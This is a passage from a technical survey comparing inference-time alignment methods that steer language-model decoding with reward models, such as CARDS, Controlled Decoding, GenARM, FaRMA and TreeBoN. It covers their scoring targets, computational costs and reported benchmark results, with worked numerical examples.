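Li and colleagues are more optimistic about using ordinary reward models on unfinished responses, provided the text stops in the right place. CARDS ends segments at points of uncertainty, which tend to be where a new phrase or idea begins. On HH-RLHF, the reward model was more accurate at these points than after fixed-length segments, and nearly as accurate as on complete responses. Its scores at these points also correlated more strongly with those of the finished responses. Li and colleagues conclude that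 a prefix's score at these points approximates its value.

A full stop can also be a good place to end a segment. Ending segments there, rather than using uncertainty to choose the stopping point, raised GPT-4's rating of the responses slightly, from 7.66 to 7.80 out of 10, but increased the number of base-model passes from 568 to 880.

This is probably because a prefix ending at a full stop resembles a complete response, which is what the reward model has learned to score. "I am sorry about the delay." could be a whole reply, but "I am sorry about the" could not. This also suggests that the score measures how good the reply would be if it ended there. That is closer to quality so far than to expected reward, so the sentence about the depot would still score too high.

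Li and colleagues also found that scores tend to rise as the prefix grows, which counts against treating a prefix's score as a value, meaning the expected final reward. If it were one, the average score over the base model's own responses would be the same at every length, because the expected final reward doesn't change on average as the base model continues writing. CARDS raises its acceptance threshold along the response to compensate for the rise. The scores may still rank candidates of equal length correctly, but comparing a short segment with a long one is riskier.

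The results of Li and colleagues and those of Xie and colleagues are compatible, since both fit a reward model that is unreliable mid-phrase and fairly informative at the end of a sentence. Xie and colleagues cut responses after a fixed number of tokens, often mid-phrase, and tested the scores against human choices between two responses. Li and colleagues chose better stopping points and measured how well a prefix's score correlated with the same model's score for the finished response. A high correlation is easier to achieve than agreement with human choices, because the prefix and the finished response overlap and share a prompt. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response, which raises the correlation without helping to choose between responses.

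Guidance uses the reward model to choose between continuations of the same prefix, and neither test reproduces that choice. A direct test would sample several continuations of one prefix, have the base model complete each one many times, and check whether the reward model's scores for the unfinished responses rank them in the same order as their average final rewards.

### Completing the response before scoring it

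During generation, lookahead completes each candidate before scoring it. A language model writes the rest of the response, and the reward model scores the finished text. The method assigns that score to the candidate and discards the completion. The reward model therefore scores only finished responses, the kind of text it learned from. If the base model writes the completions, their average reward estimates the value of the prefix.

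Lookahead is very slow at token level. For a 256-token response with ten candidates per token, completing each candidate once adds 326,400 generated tokens, or 1,275 times the length of the response. Under the idealised timings for an 8-billion-parameter model on its own chip, the user would wait about seven minutes instead of 3.4 seconds, even with all ten completions running in parallel. Lookahead is much faster with segments because the method makes fewer choices. With four candidates for each 32-token segment, it adds 3,584 tokens, and the wait is about 15 seconds.

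One completion per candidate also gives a noisy estimate. In the parcel example, the list of reasons has a much lower expected reward than the question, but comparing a single completion of each would rank the list higher 20% of the time. Averaging four completions of each reduces this error rate to about 6%, with ties broken at random, but requires generating four times as many tokens.

Transfer Q\*, a 2024 method, is one of those that Xie and colleagues list as generating a complete response for each candidate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, describe it as relying on "costly multi-token lookahead with high variance". They compared it with ARGS on two small models, using a separate reward model as the judge and 100 prompts from each of two benchmarks (higher is better):

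| Base model and benchmark | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 |

Both methods improved the responses to harmful requests, but neither improved the responses to general instructions. Transfer Q\* did better than ARGS in only one of the four tests, where it avoided most of the damage that ARGS caused. Both methods were baselines in a paper that promotes a competing method, so better settings might have helped either one. In all four tests, Hu and colleagues obtained higher scores with a model they trained to estimate the value of each prefix. This model needs no completions while the response is being written.

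## Reward models that score every token

A model that scores prefixes directly still has to learn from judgements of complete responses, so its designer must decide what those judgements imply about each prefix. Published designs differ in this choice, and their scores don't all mean the same thing.

### Predicting the final reward

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a prefix scorer *V* to predict the value of a prefix, which is the average reward of the base model's completions of that prefix. They start with an ordinary reward model for complete responses and give two ways to train the scorer.

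In the first, CD-FUDGE, the base model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and that score becomes the target for every prefix of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FUDGE}}=\tfrac12\sum_{t}\big(V(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y)\big)^2,\qquad y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)$$

The reward for one response is weak evidence of the value of its prefixes, but a scorer trained to minimise squared error learns the average reward over many responses that share a prefix. If three responses that begin "I am sorry" receive rewards of 2, 2 and −1, the best prediction for that prefix is their mean, 1.

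The second method, CD-Q, relies on the fact that a prefix's value is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The loss has the same form, with this target in place of the final reward:

$$v_t=\begin{cases}\sum_{z}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V(x,[y_{\le t},z]) & \text{if the response is unfinished}\\ r(x,y) & \text{if it is complete}\end{cases}$$

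Suppose after "I am" the base model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.6, "afraid" 0.3 and "unable" 0.1, and the scorer currently scores the extended prefixes 1.2, 1.6 and −1.0. The target for "I am" is then the average of these scores weighted by probability, which is 1.10. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model or a person wrote, while CD-FUDGE needs responses from the base model itself.

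During generation, Controlled Decoding multiplies the base model's probability for each next token *z* by exp(λ*V*), where *V* is the value of the prefix with *z* added and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that weighs the gain in value from the next token against the KL divergence at that token.

This objective differs from the one behind π\* because it values a prefix as if the base model will write the rest without guidance. In the parcel example, Controlled Decoding would therefore favour asking for the order number at any λ, whereas π\* favours the list of reasons at β = 0.5.

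Controlled Decoding needs one scorer pass per token if the scorer outputs a value for every possible next token. If the scorer outputs only one value, it needs a pass for each candidate token. When Rashid and colleagues ran Controlled Decoding as a baseline, they counted about 603 reward-model calls for summaries of about 60 tokens. The long running times in their comparison therefore reflect how they implemented the scorer.

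### Whether a token carries enough meaning to score

A token-level reward model uses the prompt and the whole prefix to predict the reward of the finished response. This addresses the main objection to token-level scoring, which is that a single token means too little to judge. The word "not" has no quality of its own, but after "Your parcel has" it can change the reply completely, and the predicted reward can change with it. Adding "the" may hardly change the prediction, which is also a valid result.

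This deals with the objection about meaning, but two candidate tokens may lead to nearly the same average reward, and the difference is hard to measure when individual completions vary widely. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 after both tokens, it takes about 32 completions of each for a 0.5 difference in average reward to reach two standard errors, and about 3,200 for a difference of 0.05. A trained scorer doesn't need that many for each prefix because it shares what it learns across prompts, but small differences are still hard to learn.

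Experiments with a small PaLM 2 model fit this account. Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward and found that token-level guidance achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO or IPO, a related training method. Length is easy to control token by token because choosing or avoiding the end token has a large and predictable effect on it.

Token-level guidance improved helpfulness and harmlessness only slightly, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model. The same scorers improved both substantially when used to choose between blocks of tokens. On complete HH-RLHF pairs, the scorers matched the human choice about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model, so unfinished sentences explain only part of their weakness.

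### Comparing truncated responses

Rashid and colleagues train directly on preference pairs. Their 2024 method, PARGS, cuts both responses after *i* tokens and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the two prefixes, with a separate loss for each length:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{w,\le i})-r(x,y_{l,\le i})\big)$$

Each prefix gets the label of its complete response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the gap between two prefix scores determines the probability that a response starting with one prefix is preferred to a response starting with the other in the preference data. A prefix's score therefore reflects how often responses that start with it are preferred, which depends on how the dataset happens to continue it.

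PARGS doesn't need every possible truncation. On Reddit summaries, the average reward rose from 1.64 when the set of truncated pairs was as large as the original dataset to 2.32 at one and a half times that size and 2.36 at twice that size, then fell to 2.23 at three times that size.

The reward model outputs one number, so it must run once for each candidate. With ten candidates, Rashid and colleagues estimate that guidance adds 4.3 times the base model's computation when the base model is GPT2-large. With Llama-2-7B, it adds 0.47 times the base model's computation, because the reward model is about a twentieth of the base model's size. Best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's computation in both cases.

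They also prove that PARGS's probability for the next token is proportional to the ratio of two RLHF policies, one for prefixes of length *i* and one for prefixes of length *i* − 1, so PARGS doesn't follow any single RLHF policy. They accept this to keep the method tractable.

Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in PARGS. For example, a dataset might have three comparisons, in which response A beats B, and B beats both C and D. A is the best response, but A, C and D all begin with the same tokens. This shared opening wins only one of the three comparisons, so PARGS learns to score it about 0.69 below B's opening and steers away from A.

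### The average completion or the best one

Rashid and colleagues make a related criticism of Controlled Decoding in the same paper. Suppose that, under the base model, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding values the openings at their average rewards, 0 and 4, so it favours the second, although only the first can lead to the best response. They argue that the score shouldn't depend on the base model, because that is the model the method is trying to improve.

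Their alternative, FaRMA, scores a prefix by the reward of its best completion. Training alternates between the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a loss that ties each prefix to its best one-token extension:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\max}=\tfrac12\Big(V(x,y_{\le t})-\max_{z}V(x,[y_{\le t},z])\Big)^2$$

FaRMA scores every token in the vocabulary at once, so it needs only one pass per generated token. Computing the maximum in the training loss also takes only one pass. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a prefix that can lead to the best response scores at least as high as any other.

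As with the parcel replies, this ranking isn't always right, because the base model may not produce the best completion. The exact target π\* ranks the opening that can lead to 6 first when β is below about 3, and the one that always leads to 4 first when β is higher. FaRMA also takes its maximum over the whole vocabulary, so if the network wrongly gives one unlikely token a high score, the error raises the target for the prefix before it.

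### A reward made of token probabilities

GenARM starts from a different idea. Xu and colleagues use a second language model, π<sub>r</sub>, as the reward model, and define the reward of a response as the log-probability that π<sub>r</sub> gives it:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The total splits into token rewards automatically. Training compares the totals for complete responses, with a constant β<sub>r</sub> that sets the scale:

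$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big)$$

At each step, one pass of the base model and one of π<sub>r</sub> give a probability for every possible next token. GenARM then samples from

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\cdot\,\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that a reward model of this form can represent the target for any output distribution that an ordinary reward model can reach under the KL-penalised objective. Its rewards are log-probabilities, so they can't be positive, and the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one. Any reward function *r* can be made to meet these constraints by replacing it with log(e<sup>r</sup>/Σe<sup>r</sup>), where the sum covers all responses to the prompt. The new function differs from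 *r* only by an amount that is the same for every response to that prompt, so it implies the same preferences and the same π\*.

The theorem applies to the rewards of complete responses. It doesn't follow that the token rewards lead to the right choice at each step, as a small example shows. Suppose there are only four possible responses:

| Complete response | Reward | Base model's probability |
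|---|---|---|
| Thursday morning | 3 | 0.5% |
| Thursday maybe | 0 | 49.5% |
| Soon hopefully | 1 | 25% |
| Soon enough | 1 | 25% |

A π<sub>r</sub> that fits these rewards perfectly gives "Thursday" a probability of about 80%, because "Thursday morning" has a high reward. The base model gives the two first tokens equal probability, so at β = 1 GenARM also picks "Thursday" about 80% of the time. The exact target π\* picks it only 30% of the time. The base model is so unlikely to write "morning" after "Thursday" that, even with guidance, "morning" follows only 17% of the time. The average reward is 0.61 with GenARM and 0.85 with π\*.

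More preference data wouldn't fix this. For GenARM to match π\* here, π<sub>r</sub> would have to give "Thursday morning" a lower total probability than "Soon hopefully", which contradicts the rewards. This happens because a perfectly fitted π<sub>r</sub> counts every completion of a token equally, however unlikely the base model is to write that completion.

Real training leaves more room for error, because a limited set of pairs doesn't determine the token probabilities. In their HH-RLHF tests, Xu and colleagues start π<sub>r</sub> from the base model, which may help it keep giving plausible completions higher probability. They also show a pair of responses in which "respect" and "kind" earn high rewards while "ignore" and "cruel" earn low ones. This result is encouraging, but the example is an easy one because the two responses are otherwise identical.

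| Design | What its score represents | Output of one pass | Reward-model passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | Average reward of the base model's completions | Value of every possible next token | 1 |
| PARGS | How often responses with this prefix win in the data | Score of one prefix | 1 per candidate |
| FaRMA | Reward of the best completion | Score of every possible next token | 1 |
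| GenARM | The token's part of the total reward | Log-probability of every possible next token | 1 |

### How the token-level methods compare

Rashid and colleagues compared three of these designs with ARGS and DPO. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 Reddit posts and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. A separate reward model scored the complete responses:

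| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes, summaries | Reward, dialogue | Minutes, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |

The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19. FaRMA's lead over PARGS on summaries is about twice the uncertainty in the difference, but its lead on dialogue could easily be due to chance. A FaRMA model half the size of the base model cut the dialogue time to 3 minutes but scored only 1.41.

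PARGS had done better in its own paper, where Rashid and colleagues used GPT2-large for the summaries. Its average reward there was 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, 0.32 for Controlled Decoding and 2.41 for PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat those of ARGS 73% of the time. On HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, the difference between the average rewards of PARGS and ARGS was within the margin of error. PARGS beat ARGS in 49% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and tied in 11%, but it lost to DPO in 59%.

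Controlled Decoding came last among the guided methods in all five reward comparisons in these two papers, although some of the gaps were small. A competing group ran those tests, but the token-level result on helpfulness and harmlessness in the original paper was also weak. A precisely defined target doesn't help much if the scorer can't estimate it accurately enough to tell tokens apart.

For GenARM, Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

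| GenARM against | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Transfer Q\* | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

The wins over the two guided methods are clear, but the result against DPO is effectively a draw because the sampling error of a win rate from 300 prompts is nearly 3 percentage points. To save time, the researchers limited Transfer Q\* to generating only 20 tokens of each completion, so its reward model still scored unfinished text.

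Generating 128 tokens took 7.28 seconds with GenARM, 7.74 with ARGS and 130.53 with Transfer Q\*. GenARM was only 6% faster than ARGS, while FaRMA was about six times faster than ARGS in the other comparison. Both FaRMA and GenARM score the whole vocabulary in one pass, so the difference probably comes from how each paper ran ARGS. ARGS loses little time if it scores its candidates together and reuses a cache, but a lot if it processes the whole text again for each candidate. Neither paper compares GenARM with FaRMA.

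The gap between ARGS and GenARM may matter more in long responses. On AlpacaEval 2, Xu and colleagues saw ARGS start to produce gibberish as responses grew longer. GenARM did better than both ARGS and best-of-16 when 7-billion-parameter reward models guided base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### Crediting only some tokens

In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object that GenARM has to spread a response's reward over all its tokens. To raise the total for a preferred response, GenARM may reward words like "and" or "the", which dilutes the signal from the few tokens that influenced the person's choice.

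Their method identifies those tokens by prompting the base model in two ways. One prompt asks for helpful, accurate and polite answers, and the other for less helpful answers that leave out important information. For each token of a labelled response, they calculate the difference between its log-probabilities under the two prompts:

$$\Delta_t=\big|\log\pi^{\text{pos}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi^{\text{neg}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|$$

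They divide Δ<sub>t</sub> by its average over the response and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1. Tokens that score below a threshold get no reward. For the other tokens, the reward is the score itself if people preferred the response, and the negative of the score if they rejected it.

Suppose "sorry" has a difference of 2.0, "the" has 0.05, and the average is 0.5. With a temperature of 1, their scores are tanh(4) ≈ 1.0 and tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only "sorry". The sign of each reward still comes from the label on the whole response, so a good apology in a rejected response gets a negative reward, and a token typical of unhelpful answers gets a positive one in a preferred response.

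A smaller "doctor" model then learns from these rewards. Its training assigns each prefix a quantity called flow, which combines the token rewards so far with a learned value. The loss asks the doctor's probability for the text between two prefixes to match the ratio of their flows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=\sum_{m<n}\Big(\log\frac{F(s_n)}{F(s_m)}-\sum_{k=m}^{n-1}\log\hat\pi(y_{k+1}\mid s_k)\Big)^2$$

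Here *s*<sub>m</sub> is the prefix after *m* tokens, *F* is its flow and π̂ is the doctor. A second loss pushes the learned value of a better next token above that of a worse one by a set margin. Shen and colleagues point out that the first loss compares every pair of prefixes, so the number of training signals grows with the square of the response's length. A 22-token reply gives 253 pairs. But if the condition holds for the 22 pairs of neighbouring prefixes, it also holds for the other 231, so those add no new information.

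During generation, LLMdoctor combines the two models' probabilities much as GenARM does, running each model once per token. It therefore guides every token, and only the training rewards are sparse. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4o preferred LLMdoctor's responses to GenARM's in 58.5% of comparisons and GenARM's in 34.3%. LLMdoctor won 73.2% and lost 21.2% against ARGS, and won 57.8% and lost 35.8% against DPO.

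Its score against DPO was 61.0%, counting ties as half a win. The score fell to 56.6% without the threshold and to 53.2% without the flow loss. These results support ignoring unimportant tokens, though the flow loss seems to contribute more.

Part of the baseline comparison may not be independent of the earlier paper by Xu and colleagues. GenARM's loss rates against ARGS, Transfer Q\*, CARDS and DPO are all within half a percentage point of those in that paper, and the rate against DPO is identical. New responses and a different judge would normally produce larger differences.

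Shen and colleagues also claim that guidance like GenARM's makes a large model imitate the smaller reward model, and that this limits how good the large model can become. The earlier results don't suggest a strict limit. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, GenARM closed more than 70% of the gap between a 70-billion-parameter base model and a DPO-trained model of the same size.

### Leaving most tokens alone

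If only a few tokens affect the outcome, a method could leave the others as the base model would write them. MARA comes close to this by accepting or rejecting candidate tokens in order of probability. Its network takes as input the base model's internal representation of the prompt, the prefix and one candidate. The network has three layers and about 4 million parameters when the base model has 8 billion. If the network rejects every candidate, MARA uses the last one.

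If the network accepts the most likely token with a probability of 0.4 and the next with 0.7, MARA picks the first 40% of the time, the second 42% (0.6 × 0.7) and a later one 18%. Zhang and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty at each decision and the reward model's score at the end of the response.

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, between 65.9% and 74.0% of the tokens MARA accepted were the base model's most likely token, depending on the sampling settings. More than 95% were among its three most likely. MARA therefore accepts a less likely token at roughly a quarter to a third of positions, though ordinary sampling sometimes does too.

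The network itself adds almost no computation, but it needs the base model to process each candidate. Only rejected candidates add extra passes, because the next step reuses the pass for an accepted one. If MARA checks candidates one at a time, these acceptance rates imply at least 1.26 to 1.34 base-model passes per token.

Zhang and colleagues tested MARA on seven models and scored it by its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. Against the unaligned models, it averaged +26 on PKU-SafeRLHF and +34 on HarmfulQA, two sets of safety-related prompts. Against DPO, it averaged +9 and +13 on the same sets. The overall score can hide a trade-off, as with one Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF, where harmlessness rose by 51 points while helpfulness fell by 17.

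MARA generated 31.4 tokens per second, compared with 20.6 for Aligner, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites complete responses. The other baselines were RLHF and DPO, so these tests don't show how MARA compares with GenARM or other token-level guidance methods.

Sparse Junction Steering decides in advance which positions to leave alone. Hu and colleagues use their value model only where the base model's next-token distribution has high entropy:

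$$H=-\sum_z\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when several are plausible. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.15, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give about 1.03. In the parcel reply, entropy might be low after "I am sorry about the", where "delay" is the obvious next word, and high at the start of the next sentence. The base model already computes these probabilities, so the test adds almost no computation.

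The saving depends on how many positions pass the test. If a fifth of the positions in a 256-token response passed, guidance with ten candidates would need about 510 reward evaluations instead of 2,560. Under the idealised timings for two 8-billion-parameter models, the wait would fall from 6.8 seconds to about 4.1. The value model would still have to read the tokens it skipped, but it could read each run of skipped tokens in a single pass.

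Entropy measures the base model's uncertainty, not the importance of the choice. "Sorry" and "afraid" might be equally likely after "I am" and lead to equally good replies. A base model might also be almost certain to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", and a rule that intervenes only at high-entropy tokens would leave that token unchanged.

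## Searching over segments

Two continuations that differ by a single token often lead to nearly the same average reward, which makes them hard to rank. Continuations of ten or thirty tokens usually differ more in average reward. Segment-level search samples these longer continuations from the base model, scores them, and builds the response from the ones it keeps.

### The best of K blocks

Mudgal and colleagues use their prefix scorer on blocks of text as well as single tokens. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the base model samples *K* continuations of *M* tokens each from the current prefix. The method keeps the continuation with the highest prefix score and repeats.

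In symbols, the block it keeps is

$$z=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,\ldots,K\}}V\big(x,[y_{\le t},z_{(k)}]\big),\qquad z_{(k)}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})$$

The loop stops when the kept block contains the end token.

When *M* covers the whole response, the blockwise method is best-of-n with *n* = *K*. Setting *M* = 1 gives token-level selection, but the *K* candidates are random draws that can be identical, whereas ARGS compares *k* different tokens. If the base model gives "delay" a probability of 0.97 after "I am sorry about the", all four of four draws will be "delay" 89% of the time, and scoring them will then have no effect on the output.

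Sampling also replaces the KL penalty. The selection rule does not penalize unlikely text, but it can only select text that the base model has just generated. *K* therefore controls how strongly the method optimizes for reward, as *n* does in best-of-n.

### Several prefixes at once

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced chunk-level beam search, which carries *W* prefixes forward instead of one. In each round, the base model writes *K* continuations of *L* tokens for every prefix, and the method keeps the *W* candidates with the highest scores out of *WK*. Finished responses stay in the pool and compete with unfinished ones. Once all *W* are finished, the method returns the one with the highest score.

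With *W* = 1, this is the blockwise method with a different score. If *L* is also long enough to cover the whole response, it is best-of-n. With *L* = 1 and every token in the vocabulary as a successor, it is ordinary beam search.

Keeping a second prefix helps when the early scores are misleading. Suppose the parcel reply so far is "I am sorry about the delay." and the search compares four candidates for the next sentence, with invented scores. "The parcel left our depot this morning." scores 2.0, "Could you send me the order number?" scores 1.6, and the other two score below 1. A search with *W* = 1 and *K* = 4 keeps only the statement about the depot. A search with *W* = 2 and *K* = 2 also keeps the question, and the base model writes two continuations of each. If the continuations of the question score 2.4 and 2.1 and those of the statement score 1.3 and 1.1, the search drops the statement.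 Both searches generate four candidates per round.

Zhou and colleagues score a prefix *y*′ with two small language models, one from before preference training and one from after it:

$$s(y')=\log\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y'\mid x)$$

This score has a precise meaning if the tuned model is the exact target π\* for the untuned one. The probability that π\* gives to a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all the responses that begin with that prefix. Adding up the formula for π\* over those responses gives

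$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\;\Big|\;x,\,y'\Big]-\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every prefix, so the score ranks prefixes exactly as π\* does, without lookahead. This works because the score divides by the untuned model's probability. In the example where GenARM wrongly favours "Thursday", the ratio at β = 1 ranks the two words correctly, giving −0.50 for "Thursday" and 0.33 for "Soon".

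A tuned model only approximates π\*. The expectation also averages over completions by the small untuned model, but a different and usually much larger model writes the response. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, might therefore give a low score to an opening that Llama 3 8B could finish well.

The small models only score text, so their vocabulary can differ from the large model's. The search needs samples from the large model but not its probabilities, so it also works when that model is available only through an API. Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because the API doesn't keep a cache between calls and must process the whole prefix again for every chunk.

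### Tree-structured best-of-n

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) adds pruning during generation to best-of-n. It divides the maximum length into equal layers. The base model first writes *N* openings, each one layer long. After each layer except the last, the method keeps the best *N*/*c* candidates and the base model writes *c* continuations of each, so there are *N* again. The method therefore generates as many tokens in total as best-of-n with *N* candidates.

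Their usual settings are *N* = 128, *c* = 4 and four layers. For a 192-token response, the base model writes 128 openings of 48 tokens, the search keeps 32 of them, and each gets four continuations. Two more rounds of pruning and extension produce 128 complete responses.

Apart from the scoring, TreeBoN is the same procedure as chunk-level beam search with *W* = 32, *K* = 4 and *L* = 48. With these settings, it prunes only three times in 192 tokens, each time among 128 candidates. Zhou and colleagues used *W* = 4, *K* = 4 and *L* = 5 in several experiments, so their search would choose among 16 candidates nearly 40 times over the same length.

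Chunk-level beam search uses the log-probability ratio throughout, including for the final choice, while TreeBoN switches to an ordinary reward model to choose among the complete responses. TreeBoN's partial score therefore only has to place good candidates in the top quarter, not identify the best one.

That partial score is a weighted version of the log-probability ratio, in which each token's contribution shrinks with its position:

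$$s(y_{\le T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Qiu and colleagues chose these weights because they worked best among the variants they tested. The argument that the ratio ranks prefixes in the same order as π\* applies only to the unweighted sum. With the weights, the first 48 tokens still carry about 80% of the total weight when TreeBoN prunes for the last time, at 144 tokens. Continuations of the same parent share those tokens, so their relative ranking depends on the newer text. When candidates have different openings, one with a strong start can outrank another despite a poor middle.

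TreeBoN differs from speculative rejection, an earlier method that stops generating weak candidates partway through and doesn't replace them. Qiu and colleagues describe speculative rejection as TreeBoN with one continuation per parent (*c* = 1). But under their formula, that setting keeps all *N* candidates, which is plain best-of-n.

### Testing one candidate at a time

A search can also compare each candidate with a target instead of with other candidates. The idea comes from rejection sampling, which can in principle sample from π\* exactly. The base model generates a response, and the method accepts it with probability exp(*r*/β) divided by its largest possible value. If the method rejects the response, the base model generates another.

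For whole responses, this is usually hopeless. If the best possible reward is 8.5 and a typical response scores 5.5, the typical response has a 1.4% chance of acceptance at β = 0.7. CARDS makes the procedure practical by testing one segment at a time and replacing the maximum with a lower target. Li and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The base model writes tokens until the entropy of its next-token distribution reaches a threshold. The segment ends just before the uncertain token, or at a length limit such as 32 tokens.
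2. An ordinary reward model scores the prompt, the prefix and the new segment together.
3. CARDS compares this score *r* with a target τ(*t*), where *t* is the number of response tokens so far. It always accepts a segment that reaches the target, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp((*r* − τ(*t*))/β).
4. After a rejection, the base model writes a new segment from the same prefix.

The target rises along the response:

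$$\tau(t)=r_0+\frac{t\,(r^*-r_0)}{n},\qquad r_0=(1-\alpha)\,r(x)+\alpha\,r^*$$

Here *r*\* is the reward the finished response should reach, *n* is the maximum length and *r*(*x*) is the reward model's score for the prompt alone. The target rises because longer prefixes tend to score higher. It starts above *r*(*x*) because Li and colleagues consider early segments more important for alignment.

The trace below uses the CARDS settings for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model: *r*\* = 8.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.7 and *n* = 128. The scores are invented. If the prompt scores 2.5, *r*<sub>0</sub> is 5.5. CARDS accepts a segment when a random number between 0 and 1 is below the acceptance probability.

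| Candidate segment | *t* | Target | Score | Acceptance probability | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am sorry about the delay. | 7 | 5.66 | 5.9 | 100% | 0.83 | Accept |
| Late parcels are normal. | 12 | 5.78 | 4.3 | 12% | 0.55 | Reject |
| The parcel left our depot this morning. | 15 | 5.85 | 5.5 | 61% | 0.41 | Accept |

The last segment passes although its score is below the target. Li and colleagues write that the rule keeps rewards from falling below τ(*t*), but that is true only as β approaches zero. At β = 0.7, a segment that scores one point below the target still passes 24% of the time.

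The rule also ignores score differences above the target. CARDS always accepts a segment that reaches the target, even if another would score far higher, whereas best-of-*K* selection and π\* would both favor the higher-scoring segment. But CARDS generates few segments for easy passages because it stops at the first acceptable one, while a blockwise search always generates all *K*.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, keep the acceptance test but use short blocks of a fixed number of tokens. Their target rises with each block, from a starting value τ<sub>0</sub> set in the same way as *r*<sub>0</sub>. For block *k* of *K*, it is

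$$\tau(k)=\tau_0+\frac{k}{K}\,(r^*-\tau_0)$$

Fixed blocks avoid the entropy calculation. They also suit batches better than CARDS's segments, because every response in a batch reaches the end of its block at the same step.

The drawback is that blocks can end anywhere. With blocks of eight tokens, STARS would have to judge "I am sorry about the delay. The" in the parcel reply. Quamar and colleagues say they rely on process reward models, which learn to score intermediate steps. However, their scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness is a general-purpose reward model with 0.3 billion parameters, and calling it a process reward model doesn't establish that it can judge text that stops mid-phrase.

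### Where a segment should end

Segments can end after a fixed number of tokens, at punctuation, or where entropy is high. Each of these rules can split this ordinary sentence awkwardly: "Your parcel no. 41 is not lost but held at customs until Thursday." The sentence has 15 tokens if each word, number and full stop counts as one.

| Rule | Segments | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Every six tokens | "Your parcel no. 41 is" / "not lost but held at customs" / "until Thursday." plus three tokens of the next sentence | The first segment stops just before the news, and the last runs into another sentence |
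| At a full stop | "Your parcel no." / "41 is not lost but held at customs until Thursday." | The rule mistakes an abbreviation for the end of a sentence |
| Entropy of at least 3.0 | "Your parcel no." / "41 is" / "not lost but held at customs until Thursday." | The base model can't predict the number, so the segment ends before it |

The entropy row uses assumed values of 4.1 before "41", 3.2 before "not" and less than 3.0 elsewhere. If the values are 2.6 before "held", 2.9 before "customs" and below 2.0 at the remaining positions, lowering the threshold to 2.0 adds breaks before "held" and "customs" and makes "held at" its own segment.

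The right threshold depends on the model. Li and colleagues used 3.0 for Llama and 2.0 for Mistral, and they recommend adjusting it until responses have five to ten segments. If a model is confident almost everywhere, few positions reach the threshold, so most segments end at the length limit and CARDS behaves much like a fixed-length method.

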